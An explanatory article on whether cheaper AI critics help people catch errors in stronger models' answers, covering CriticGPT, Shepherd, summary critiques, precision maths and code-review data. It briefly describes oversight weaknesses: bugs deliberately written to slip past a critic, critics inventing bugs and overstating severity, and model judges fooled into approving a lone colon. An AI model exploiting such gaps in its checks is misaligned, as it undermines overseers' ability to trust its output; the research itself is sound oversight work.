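# Critiques from a cheaper AI model on a stronger model's answers: do they help users find errors?

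## What the critic does and how its help is measured

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write a fluent answer to almost any question, but some answers contain errors, and readers often cannot tell which ones. One remedy is to show another model the question and the answer and ask it what is wrong. The model that wrote the answer is the *answering model*, the model that looks for faults is the *critic*, and the critic's comment is the *critique*. A critique may contain a verdict ("this answer is wrong"), reasons, evidence such as a passage from a source, or all three. A *flag* is a critic's statement that the answer contains an error. The *judge* reads the answer and the critique and decides whether the answer is correct. The judge is normally the user, but in some experiments it is another model.

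The critic costs less to run than the answering model and is usually less accurate, so it would probably have answered the user's question worse. It may still catch mistakes in the stronger model's answer, but it may also flag parts that it can't assess correctly.

Suppose a user asks a strong model for a short history of the Suez Canal. According to the answer, the canal opened in 1869, it joins the Mediterranean to the Red Sea, ships pass through it without locks, and Egypt nationalised it in 1952. The last date is wrong, because Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the canal in July 1956. A useful critique picks out that date and corrects it. Now suppose the user tries a different cheap model, which misses the error in the date and objects to the correct statement that the canal has no locks. Its argument sounds sensible: the two seas stand at different levels, so ships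 must need locks to pass between them.

These two critiques look similar because both are short, sound confident and give a reason. A user who knows the canal will accept the correction about 1956 and reject the objection about locks. A user who does not know the canal needs the critic more, but may delete a true sentence and keep the false date.

### Why people want a second model

People who already depend on AI and have had trouble with it want this kind of checking. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reported in November on a survey of UK business leaders by GWI, a market research firm. AI was an everyday tool for 81% of the leaders, and 56% had relied on AI output for an important decision and later discovered that the output was false or misleading. Just under four in ten reported internal rework as a result, 36% reported delayed decisions,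 and 35% reported customer complaints. Some had started checking one AI's output with another, although they knew that AI makes mistakes. These self-reports are decent evidence that people want a check, but they don't show that a second model provides one.

Checking AI output by hand takes time. In a survey by the AI vendor UnlikelyAI, reported by the technology news site DIGIT, employers estimated that their staff spend 2 hours 30 minutes a week verifying, checking or redoing AI output, compared with 2 hours 41 minutes using the tools. These are only estimates, and UnlikelyAI has a commercial interest in the subject, but even half the stated checking time would be a lot. Barry (2025), in *Can AI Systems Police Themselves?*, discussed a remark by Alicia Mullery of the advisory firm Gartner that AI can make mistakes faster than people can catch them. Barry described organisations that have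 responded by using models to check other models, but thought it dangerous to rely on that alone.

A critic that runs on every answer has to be cheap, because one as expensive as the answering model would double the bill. Developers already sell suitable pairs of models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for a customer's hardest projects and Sol as the efficient one for everyday work, so a customer could use Sol as a cheaper critic of Astra's answers. Some commercial products have a critic built in.

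### What "cheaper" means

"Cheaper" can refer to a model's price, size or accuracy. People tend to assume that a low-priced model is also small and less accurate, which is often but not always true. Only accuracy directly affects whether the critic can find the answering model's errors.

The research group Epoch AI has tracked the cost of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that this cost falls about 13-fold a year. Their main example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on it for an average of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored just as well for 0.04 cents a question. The longer report, Roodman's *The plunging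 price of thought* (2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. It finds that the cost falls fastest just after models first reach a given score, by 66% a quarter, and that the decline slows to 32% a quarter two years later.

The exact rate is uncertain. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market, and earlier estimates disagree widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites figures from about 3-fold a year, on one set of competition mathematics problems, to 1,000-fold a year at some levels of performance. But all of these estimates show the price falling fast, so a cheap model need not be weak. On that science exam, a cheap model from mid-2026 could match a leading model from early 2025. Both the cheap critic and the answering model in a 2023 study were also far weaker than their counterparts today, so only the gap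 in ability between them might carry over.

That gap can disappear. Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing firm, combines many benchmarks into a single score called the Intelligence Index. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Sol a score of 57, on par with the older GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of the cost per task. If GPT-6.2 Sol critiqued GPT-6 Astra's answers, the critic would be much cheaper than the answering model and, by this measure, no weaker. In the same month, Artificial Analysis found Google's Gemini 4 Neon slightly stronger than Gemini 4 Carbon at about 17% lower cost per task.

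A critic can be cheaper per token or per task. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 per million tokens it reads and $10 per million it writes. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40, which is 20% less than GPT-6 Astra, so the older model must have cost $10 and $50. Sol therefore costs a fifth as much per token as GPT-6 Astra. It costs rather less than a fifth as much per task, because the cost of a task also depends on how many tokens a model uses. Users can also change a model's cost per task by setting how much effort it puts into reasoning, so a "cheaper critic" might be the answering model itself on a lower setting.

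Models also differ in size, which is the number of parameters, the adjustable values set during training. Size determines what hardware a model needs. Small models matter to people who want to run a critic on their own machine, perhaps because the answers are confidential. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed the most advanced models by a year or less on several measures. Many experiments use a small and a large model from one family as their weak and strong models. Developers of the leading commercial models seldom publish sizes, so a user who picks a critic from a price list usually has to guess its size.

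Accuracy depends on the task, and a model with a lower overall score can do better on some tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored six points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. That month, Artificial Analysis also published results for a test of professional document reading. Models had to combine evidence from tables, footnotes and text across 100 PDFs, and they got credit for a task only if they satisfied every criterion. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28.2% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 26.2%, so GPT-5.6 Sol might have been the better choice for a question about a long contract. A new version of a model can also do worse than the old one on some tasks. GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor overall but 14 points lower on a test of questions about software, where it more often left out key facts.

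Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer to a factual question. At maximum effort, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. This seems relevant to critics because one that guesses freely would be a nuisance. But the test has models answer questions, and a model that guesses at answers won't necessarily invent faults in someone else's.

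### Counting hits and false alarms

To score a critic, experimenters need answers they already know to be correct or wrong. The critic either flags or passes each answer, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows them for an invented critic that reads 100 answers, 20 of them wrong.

| | Critic flags the answer | Critic passes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is wrong (20) | 15 errors caught | 5 errors missed |
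| Answer is correct (80) | 8 false alarms | 72 rightly passed |

The *detection rate* is the share of wrong answers that the critic flags, which is 15 of 20, or 75%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of correct answers that it flags, which is 8 of 80, or 10%. Neither rate is very informative alone, because a critic that flagged every answer would have a 100% detection rate and a 100% false alarm rate.

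A user reading a critique needs to know how likely a flag is to be right. *Precision* measures this as the share of the critic's flags that point to real errors. The invented critic raised 23 flags, and if all 15 of its catches name the true fault, its precision is 15 out of 23, or about 65%. Roughly one flag in three would be a false alarm. Precision also depends on how many errors there are to find, so the same critic has lower precision when the answering model makes fewer errors.

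A critic can be right that an answer is wrong but name the wrong fault. In the Suez Canal example, the answer did contain an error, but the critic's objection to the locks gives the user a false lead. An experimenter who scores only verdicts would still record a success. If 3 of the 15 catches were of this kind, the detection rate would stay at 75%, while precision would fall to 12 out of 23, or 52%. Studies differ on whether they score the verdict or the stated fault, and a detection rate based on verdicts can overstate the performance of a critic that objects often but is vague about specific faults.

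Papers in this field also use "true positive" in opposite senses. Some follow the medical convention, in which a positive result means that the test found what it was looking for, so a true positive is a real error that the critic flagged. Others treat the critic as a verifier that approves good answers, so a true positive is a correct answer that the critic passed, and the share of wrong answers caught is called the true negative rate. The critic in the table has a true positive rate of 75% by the medical convention and 90% by the verifier convention. A reader who takes the 90% as the share of errors caught will overestimate how many the critic catches. From here on, "detection rate" means the share of wrong answers flagged and "false alarm rate" means the share of correct answers flagged, whatever terms the original papers use.

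### Whether the user ends up better off

All these measures describe the critic, but its usefulness also depends on how users respond to it. Even a critic that scores well does no good if users ignore it. Users may benefit a lot from a mediocre critic if they can tell its sound objections from its silly ones. The most important measure is therefore user accuracy, which compares how often users judge answers correctly with and without the critique.

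Suppose a user judges the same 100 answers alone and gets 82 right. The critic got 87 right, catching 15 errors and passing 72 correct answers. The next table shows how the two sets of judgements might overlap and what the user does after reading the critiques.

| | Critic is right | Critic is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User alone is right (82) | 74: no disagreement | 8: user gives way on 4, stands firm on 4 |
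| User alone is wrong (18) | 13: user gives way on 7, stands firm on 6 | 5: no disagreement |

With the critiques, the user judges 85 answers correctly: 74 on which the user and the critic were both right, 7 on which the critique led the user to correct a mistake, and 4 on which the user kept a correct judgement despite a mistaken objection. That is three more than the user judges correctly alone.

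*Over-reliance* means following the critic when it is wrong and doing worse than one would have done alone, as the user did on the 4 correct answers they gave up. *Under-reliance* means ignoring the critic when it is right, as the user did on 6 answers. The net gain of three is the 7 repairs minus the 4 losses. Very different users could have the same net gain, such as one with 3 repairs and no losses and another with 11 repairs and 8 losses.

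The comparison with the critic alone is easy to forget. This user scored 85 with the critiques, slightly less than the 87 they would have scored by always accepting the critic's verdicts. When the two disagreed, the user gave way about half the time, whether the critic was right or wrong. The user did better than when working alone because the critic was right more often in those disagreements, and hardly at all because the user could tell good objections from bad. A user who could always tell them apart would have scored 95, well above either the user or the critic alone. If an experiment reports only that "users did better with the critique", readers cannot tell these cases apart. It is also useful to compare these scores with the 80 that someone would have scored by approving every answer unread.

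To measure over-reliance, the experimenter has to know what the user would have decided without help. One design asks for a judgement, shows the critique, and then asks again. This shows each change of mind, but people who have committed themselves to a view may defend it more stubbornly than they would in ordinary use. Another design gives critiques to one group and withholds them from another. This is closer to ordinary use and gives a clean estimate of the net effect, but it cannot show which individual judgements the critique corrected and which it made wrong. Asking users whether they found the critique helpful does not measure over-reliance, since they might well have found the objection about the locks helpful.

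Accuracy also gives all mistakes equal weight, which users rarely do. Someone checking the dose of a medicine would accept many false alarms to catch one dangerous error, but someone checking a pub quiz would not, because the minutes spent on a groundless objection may matter more to them than the error.

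## The case that a cheaper critic helps

People who expect a cheaper critic to help argue that a critic can often find a fault in an answer it could not have written, and that a user can often check an objection they would not have thought of. If both claims are true, neither the critic nor the user has to be as good as the answering model.

### Why criticising can be easier than answering

In the Suez Canal example, the answering model had to get four facts right, but the critic needed only one of them, the year of nationalisation, to write a useful critique, as long as it didn't comment on the locks.

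Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, argue that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them. They compare this with the idea in complexity theory that, for many puzzles, checking a proposed solution takes far less work than finding one. One of their test tasks was a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, in which the model gets a list of short clauses, such as "g is false, or f is true, or a is true", and has to make each variable true or false so that every clause holds. This can take a lot of trial and error, because changing a variable to repair one clause may break another. But a single failed clause is enough to refute an answer. If the answer makes g true and f and a false, the clause above fails, and someone who couldn't solve the puzzle can confirm that by looking up three values.

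A cheap critic may not be strong enough for the theory to apply. In the complexity-theory version, the person has limited computing power and the model has no limit, so the model will find a valid objection if there is one, and the person can accept any answer that survives. A weak critic might miss a valid objection, so its failure to find one is much weaker evidence that an answer is right than a good objection is that the answer is wrong.

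Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether 32 university graduates answered school mathematics questions more accurately after reading other people's work. Participants got 66% right working alone, 83% when they judged between two other people's worked solutions, and 91% when they also read two such judgements. The time per question hardly changed. Much of the gain came from having more people work on each question, since a majority vote among people working alone, with about the same total effort, got 82% right.

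Critiques added less when a model wrote both the answers and the critiques. On harder mathematics questions, participants scored 44% alone, 69% after reading two answers by the open model Qwen2.5-72B, and 70% after also reading that model's critiques. On an English exam, with a version of Qwen about a tenth of the size, the scores were 34%, 59% and 67%. The smaller model's critiques reached the right answer only 62% of the time, so participants did better than if they had copied them.

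Some answers are no easier to criticise than to write. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) describes critics that saw a geometry problem and a proposed final value without the working. With no steps to check, such a critic more or less has to solve the problem itself. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini rejected an answer with high confidence, it was right about 80% of the time. The larger GPT-5.4, in a separate test, was right 78% of the time. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to deal with climate change, where checking the plan raises economic questions that may be just as hard. The argument for a cheaper critic works best when an answer shows its working and has a fault in one identifiable place.

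### The 2022 experiment on summaries

Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, ran their main experiment before the release of ChatGPT. The answering model read a story or article and summarised one aspect of it. In one story, the narrator describes a quiet king who never gives orders and does all the work himself. When the model was asked about the setting, its answer was a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the answer should mention the video game setting, because the king is Steve from Minecraft.

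OpenAI paid labellers to write critiques of the model's summaries, then trained the model to write similar ones. Labellers also marked which of the model's own critiques were helpful, and the model learned to predict those marks. The same model learned to write both the summaries and the critiques, so the critic was exactly as strong as the answering model.

The researchers then asked labellers to list every fault they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight of the model's critiques, which they could adopt with a click. The assisted labellers found about 50% more faults. They found something wrong with 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for labellers working alone.

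To test whether the longer lists just meant that labellers had accepted bad objections, the researchers had some labellers write summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Other labellers found the intended flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with critiques. The summary writers also judged all the other objections, and considered 73% valid when labellers worked alone and 71% when they had critiques. Critiques raised the number of valid objections per summary from 0.62 to 0.96.

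These gains against flaws that people had designed to fool readers are real but modest. Even with help, labellers missed more than half of the planted flaws. Across the whole experiment, most of the extra faults they found were minor, and many were omissions. The labellers had instructions to read only as much of the text as they needed, so some critiques may have pointed out faults that a careful reader would have seen anyway. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) acknowledges that people do not find the task difficult and need only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary.

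The researchers had first tried a task closer to a user's real decision, in which labellers chose the better of two answers. Critiques written by people made a measurable difference, but the model's critiques brought only small improvements that could have been due to chance. The researchers dropped the task because it needed too much labelling.

Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but they also wrote summaries that were harder to criticise. Labellers found no fault in fewer than 15% of summaries by the weakest models and in more than 30% of those by the best. When each model criticised its own work, the critiques improved faster than the faults became harder to find. A cheap critic of a strong model writes worse critiques and has to find faults that are harder to spot. The pattern was less clear on artificial tasks such as 3-SAT, and Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to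 think it holds generally.

### Faults a model can detect but not explain

A model may correctly rate an answer as faulty but be unable to describe the fault. Similarly, almost anyone can tell a cat from a dog in a photograph, but few people can explain how they do it.

Saunders and colleagues measured this gap by having a model write two answers to the same question and comparing two ways of choosing the better one. The first used the model's own estimate of how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, people rated how valid and serious the critiques were, and the researchers kept the answer with the less damaging critique. If the estimates pick better answers than the critiques do, the model has detected flaws that its critiques don't describe.

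On summaries, the estimates picked better answers than the critiques did, and the gap was about the same in small and large models. The estimates also did better on 3-SAT, but the critiques did better on addition and on a reading test. The estimates can be right for reasons that would not help a reader. For instance, a model might recognise the writing style of a labeller whose summaries tend to have faults.

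Because of this gap, a bare warning from a critic may contain information that its written critique lacks. But the user cannot check a bare warning, so the second half of the argument for critics does not apply to it. A written critique can also identify a bug that a judging model misses. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained one set of models to judge whether someone had tampered with a piece of code and another to write critiques of it. In the tenth of cases where the best judging model was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time.

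### CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, tested critics on computer code. Their critic, CriticGPT, took a programming request and ChatGPT's code as input, quoted the lines it flagged as faulty and commented on each. Both models belonged to the GPT-4 family and started from the same partly trained version.

To train CriticGPT, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe them. The contractors had access to an earlier critic and tried to write bugs that it missed at least once in three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a separate model, called a reward model, to predict these rankings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

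The tests used inserted bugs and natural ones, which ChatGPT had made itself and a human reviewer had noticed. The inserted bugs were more serious and harder for people to spot. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT, when asked for a critique, both caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent around 50 minutes on each example.

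On code with natural bugs, contractors who did not know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's to a person's 63% of the time. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that they also preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's 63% of the time. A preference is weaker evidence than a caught bug, and the contractors often disagreed about which critique was better overall. A person had also already noticed the natural bugs, whereas users most need help with bugs that people miss.

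CriticGPT sometimes described bugs that did not exist or raised nitpicks. It did this less often than ChatGPT but much more often than people did, and McAleese and colleagues call the rate, measured as the share of critiques with at least one such comment, "still quite high". Every program in the two test sets contained a real bug, so these tests do not show how often CriticGPT would object to correct answers, which users will also ask it to critique.

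Another experiment in the paper comes closer to that situation. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless, most of which were not code. Whenever it raised a problem, a new reviewer checked the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the new reviewer decided that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. Without critiques, second reviewers rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. CriticGPT evidently led people to faults that the first reviewer had missed. But about three in four of its objections did not substantially lower the rating, and persuasive but mistaken critiques could account for some of the 24%.

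#### Finding more bugs or inventing fewer

A long critique is more likely than a short one to include the real bug, and also more likely to include an invented one. McAleese and colleagues controlled the balance with a search procedure. A program makes CriticGPT quote a passage of the code and comment on it, in four different versions. The reward model scores the versions and the program keeps the best two. CriticGPT then extends each of these with another quoted passage and comment, again in four versions. After four rounds there are 28 candidate critiques, 4 from the first round and 8 from each of the others. The program selects the one with the highest total of

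reward model's score + *k* × number of passages criticised

The researchers chose *k* without knowing which value would help reviewers most. A high value favours long critiques, which catch more bugs but also invent more, and a low value favours short, cautious ones. In the experiments, critiques criticised two to five passages on average, depending on the setting. The search also reduces the saving from a cheap critic, because the critic has to generate 28 candidates for each one the user sees.

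#### Critic, person and team

Some contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments but seldom added any. Their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and far more comprehensive than those of people working alone. These critiques had fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, but more than unassisted people's. Other contractors preferred them to an unassisted person's 60% of the time, about as often as they preferred CriticGPT's own. People could recognise and remove some bad objections, which is consistent with the argument for critics, but they left others in. OpenAI says its trainers sometimes made mistakes after seeing an invented bug.

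### The file-path example

In OpenAI's example of CriticGPT at work, ChatGPT was asked to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside a folder called /safedir. ChatGPT's code found the file's full path and checked whether it began with "/safedir". CriticGPT objected that someone could bypass this check with a similarly named folder or a symbolic link, a special file that redirects to another location.

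A reader who has never written secure code can confirm the objection about folder names with one example. The path /safedir_private/salaries.txt begins with "/safedir", so the code would open the file even though it is in a different folder. The objection about links takes more knowledge to check. A link inside /safedir can lead to a file elsewhere, and the code checks the link's own path without following the link. CriticGPT suggested os.path.commonpath, which compares whole folder names. That fixes the problem with similar names but not the one with links, so a user who simply pasted it in would still have an insecure program.

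McAleese and colleagues print CriticGPT's full critique, which has two other specific comments. One was that the code opened files only for reading, although the request did not mention writing to them. The other was that error messages might reveal sensitive information. The critique ended with "these issues must be addressed". The researchers note that it overstated the severity of the other issues. A user who could not tell which comment was serious might spend as long on the other two.

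The paper also shows CriticGPT's comments on a short encryption program that a person had written. One comment warns of confusion between two similarly named software libraries, and another says the program fails to check whether anyone has altered the message. The caption states that at least one of the comments describes a bug that does not exist, but does not say which. Most readers would need some knowledge of cryptography to work that out.

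### Shepherd, a small trained critic

Both OpenAI critics were large models for their time. In *Shepherd*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) built a much smaller critic at Meta, with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on about 8,000 examples. Most came from Stack Exchange and Reddit, where one user had answered a question and another had commented on the answer. Paid annotators wrote 1,317 more.

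Human raters compared Shepherd's critiques with those of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and had no special training as a critic. Shepherd won 49.6% of the comparisons, in effect a tie, and 56% when GPT-4 was the rater. Shepherd's training seems to have mattered more than its size, because Alpaca, a model of the same size with only general training, wrote positive critiques of almost everything. In one example, an answer listed the stock market among investments with "no risk at all". Alpaca's critique praised the answer's structure, while the critiques from Shepherd and ChatGPT both rejected the answer.

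Shepherd tied with ChatGPT and offered more useful suggestions, but it was also more often wrong about whether the answer was correct. For example, one answer stated that frogs eat insects and that some species also eat fruit, vegetables and nectar. Shepherd called this inaccurate, then wrote a replacement that made much the same claim, that some frogs eat plants, fruit and vegetables and a few eat nectar. A rater might well give credit for the extra detail, but it would not help a user find an error. Wang and colleagues did not test whether anyone could find more errors with Shepherd's help.

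### How far the results carry over to a cheaper critic

The early experiments seldom paired a strong answering model with a weaker critic.

| Study | Source of the answers | Critic | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | A model, or labellers | The same model | Paid labellers |
| Wang and colleagues | Public test sets and Reddit | A small trained model | Paid raters, who only scored the critiques |
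| McAleese and colleagues | ChatGPT, often with inserted bugs | A model from the same starting point | Contractors with programming experience |
| Wen and colleagues | Qwen, in two sizes | The same model | Graduates, mostly experienced annotators |

The best evidence in these papers for a cheaper critic is indirect. McAleese and colleagues trained critics of many sizes and estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to catch inserted bugs as well as CriticGPT did without the search. If so, a specialised critic could catch as many bugs as a much larger general model. But the estimate is a rough extrapolation and applies to the kind of bug that CriticGPT trained on. On natural bugs, CriticGPT without the search could be less thorough than ChatGPT.

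In one of their less successful experiments, the researchers sampled many ChatGPT solutions to hard programming-contest problems and paired solutions that passed the tests with ones that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution in each pair, without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not help them significantly. The researchers suspect that this was because they had used far more computing power to find the solutions than to write the critiques. That imbalance makes the experiment more like the situation of a user who asks a cheap model to check an expensive answer.

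The labellers were also paid to find faults, and in the code experiments they could spend most of an hour on one answer. An ordinary user with other work to do will probably check less and may just accept the critic's verdict.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, got a less encouraging result. They had 29 professional developers review small programs with planted flaws, either from scratch or starting from a review by GPT-4. GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of the planted flaws on average, and the developers found a median of 50% with or without its help. When they started from GPT-4's review, the developers reported more issues in total, an average of 11.8 instead of 7.7, but the additional issues tended to be less serious, and they saved no time. They kept most of GPT-4's comments and focused on the lines it had mentioned, which may be why they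 found few of the flaws it had missed.

The same developers also received reviews that the researchers had written to include every planted flaw and presented as AI-generated. The developers kept nearly all the comments, so they usually reported every planted flaw. This suggests that a good enough critic would help a lot, and that GPT-4 was not good enough. The programs were not AI-generated, so the experiment did not test how a critic would do on a stronger model's code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (October 2026) still cites these findings as a warning against trusting AI reviews too much, though critics have improved a great deal since GPT-4.

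*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a much stronger successor to CriticGPT that can search a whole software project and run the code. OpenAI uses it on all proposed changes to its own software. When it comments on a change written by a person, the author alters the code 53% of the time. For changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding model, the figure is 46%. An alteration is good evidence that the comment was useful, because the author thought it worth acting on, but it does not prove that the comment was right.

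The developers of this reviewer wanted it to comment only when a comment was worth the reader's time. They express the expected value of a comment as

*p* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *p*) × *F*

where *p* is the probability that the comment is correct, *S* is what a correct comment saves, *V* is the cost of checking it and *F* is the extra harm from a false alarm. Suppose a correct comment saves 30 minutes, checking takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment with a 65% chance of being right is then worth 11 minutes on average, and one with a 20% chance costs the reader 7. The break-even point is 37.5%. With costs like these, a critic could be wrong more than half the time and still be worth reading, as long as its readers check what it tells them.

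Trębacz and colleagues also varied how many tokens the reviewer could use, which makes this partly a test of a cheaper critic, though not of a weaker one, because the reviewer and Codex are the same underlying model. With a small fraction of the tokens Codex had spent writing the code, the reviewer still found a large share of the serious issues that developers had previously confirmed. They explain that refuting a change may take only a few targeted checks, while writing a correct one often requires a broad search. Additional tokens mostly reduced false alarms. But with fewer tokens, the reviewer's detection rate fell faster on Codex's code than on code written by people. The test also included only issues that an earlier AI reviewer had raised and people had confirmed, so it could not count bugs that both reviewers missed.

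## The case that a cheaper critic adds noise

The opposite view is that the better the answering model is, the fewer errors there are for the critic to catch and the more correct answers it might object to. If errors are rare enough, even a critic that seldom objects to a correct answer will raise mostly false alarms. Screening for a rare disease has the same problem, since most of the positive results come from people who don't have it.

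### Few errors and many false flags

In an invented example, a strong model answers 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong. The critic flags 40% of the wrong answers (20) and 10% of the correct ones (95). Only 20 of its 115 flags point to real errors, a precision of about 17%, so a user who follows up a flag will find nothing wrong about five times in six.

If the same critic reviewed 1,000 answers from a weaker model, 300 of them wrong, the errors would be easier to spot. Its detection rate would rise to 70%, while its false alarm rate would stay the same.

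| | Strong answering model | Weaker answering model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in 1,000 | 50 | 300 |
| Detection rate | 40% | 70% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 10% |
| True flags | 20 | 210 |
| False flags | 95 | 70 |
| Precision | 17% | 75% |

The number of errors accounts for most of the difference. If the critic caught 70% of the strong model's errors too, its precision would rise only to 27%, and if it caught all 50, to 34%. In general,

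precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of answers that are wrong, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false alarm rate. When *p* is small, a lower *f* helps far more than a higher *d*. To make half its flags correct on the strong model's answers, this critic would have to cut its false alarm rate from 10% to about 2%.

A flag with 17% precision is still informative, because only 5% of all the answers are wrong. Someone with time to check 115 of the 1,000 answers would find 20 errors by checking the flagged ones and about 6 by choosing at random. The critic is therefore a reasonable guide to which answers to check, and it does harm mainly when users treat a flag as proof of an error. The absence of a flag is less informative, because it lowers the chance of an error only from 5% to 3.4% (30 of the 885 unflagged answers).

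### When the critic helps on balance

Low precision need not hurt a user who recognises false flags. Whether the critic helps depends on how the user reacts to each kind of flag and to the lack of one. If a missed error and an abandoned correct answer count as equally bad, the critic reduces the total number of mistakes when

*p*[*d*(*c* − *u*) − (1 − *d*)*k*] > (1 − *p*)*fw*

The new symbols describe the user:

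- *u* is the share of errors the user catches alone.
- *c* is the share the user catches once the critic has flagged them.
- *k* is the fall in the user's own catch rate when the critic flags nothing.
- *w* is the chance that the user abandons a correct answer after a false flag.

The left side is the extra errors caught as a share of all answers, and the right side is the number of correct answers lost.

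Suppose that *u* is 0.3, *c* is 0.8 and *k* is 0.1, and that the strong model again makes 50 errors in 1,000 answers. The critic flags 20 of the errors. The user would have caught 6 of those alone and now catches 16, a gain of 10. The critic passes the other 30 errors, and because the user reads unflagged answers a little less carefully, they catch 6 of these instead of 9, which reduces the gain to 7. The critic also flags 95 correct answers, and if this leads the user to abandon 7 of them, the net gain is zero, so the critic helps only if *w* is below about 7%.

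With the weaker answering model and the same user, the critic helps the user find 96 more errors and raises only 70 false flags. The user would gain more than they lost even if they abandoned every correct answer the critic flagged.

The result for the strong model is sensitive to *k*. A user who stops checking unflagged answers has a *k* of 0.3, which cuts the gain from 7 errors to 1. Trębacz and colleagues, who built OpenAI's code reviewer, call this kind of over-reliance a serious risk because teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

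A long run of false flags will probably make a user harder to fool, which lowers *w*, but it may also lead them to dismiss good objections, which lowers *c*. If *c* falls to 0.5, the gain again shrinks to 1 error.

The condition is easier to meet when a missed error is much worse than a lost correct answer, such as when the answer is a medicine dose. If a missed error is ten times as bad, the left side grows tenfold, and the critic helps as long as *w* is below about 74%.

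None of this counts the user's time. Checking the 115 flags at 5 minutes each takes about nine and a half hours. Given the time saved and lost in the earlier code-review example, the average flag on the strong model's answers loses the user 8 minutes, while the average flag on the weaker model's answers saves 15 minutes.

### False alarms in trained verifiers

Real false alarm rates can be higher than the 10% in the example. Many measurements of these rates come from verifiers, which are programs or models that approve or reject a model's answers during its training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifiers' mistakes.

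In the most striking case, AceMath-7B-RM, a small reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. On the strong model's 1,000 answers, a critic with these rates would catch 49 of the 50 errors and raise 372 false alarms, so about 12% of its flags would point to real errors. This test may overstate its detection rate, because the researchers made the wrong answers by corrupting answers, and natural errors might be harder to spot.

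Most model-based verifiers err in the other direction and approve too many answers, according to Gupta and Joshi. In one study they cover, researchers got model judges to approve a response that consisted of a single colon. But a lenient verifier can still raise many false alarms. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a language model used as a verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, it would flag 33 wrong answers and 154 correct ones, a precision of 18%, which is almost the same as in the invented example.

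Even simple programs that compare an answer with an answer key reject correct work, for instance because the key has "1/2" and the answer has "0.5". In an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, so the rejections had a precision of 61.5%. The 38.5% is not comparable with AceMath's 39.2%, which is a share of the correct answers rather than of the rejected ones.

These rates are only a rough guide to how a user's critic would perform. Many verifiers have an answer key or a set of tests, which a critic reading a new answer lacks. On the other hand, developers have less reason to keep a verifier's false alarms down. Trębacz and colleagues consider over-sensitive checks acceptable in training, where the aim is to catch as many mistakes as possible and no user has to read the objections. Someone who used such a verifier as a critic would get a balance between missed errors and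 false alarms that was chosen for training. False alarms may also be concentrated on hard questions, where users most want help, and an average rate would hide this.

### False alarms in code review

Code review shows what happens when people receive AI objections in their ordinary work. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 comments that three AI tools had posted on proposed changes to 341 open-source projects. People on the projects marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. Only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments received a reply. Developers usually ignore the comments they don't act on, so nobody learns whether those comments were wrong.

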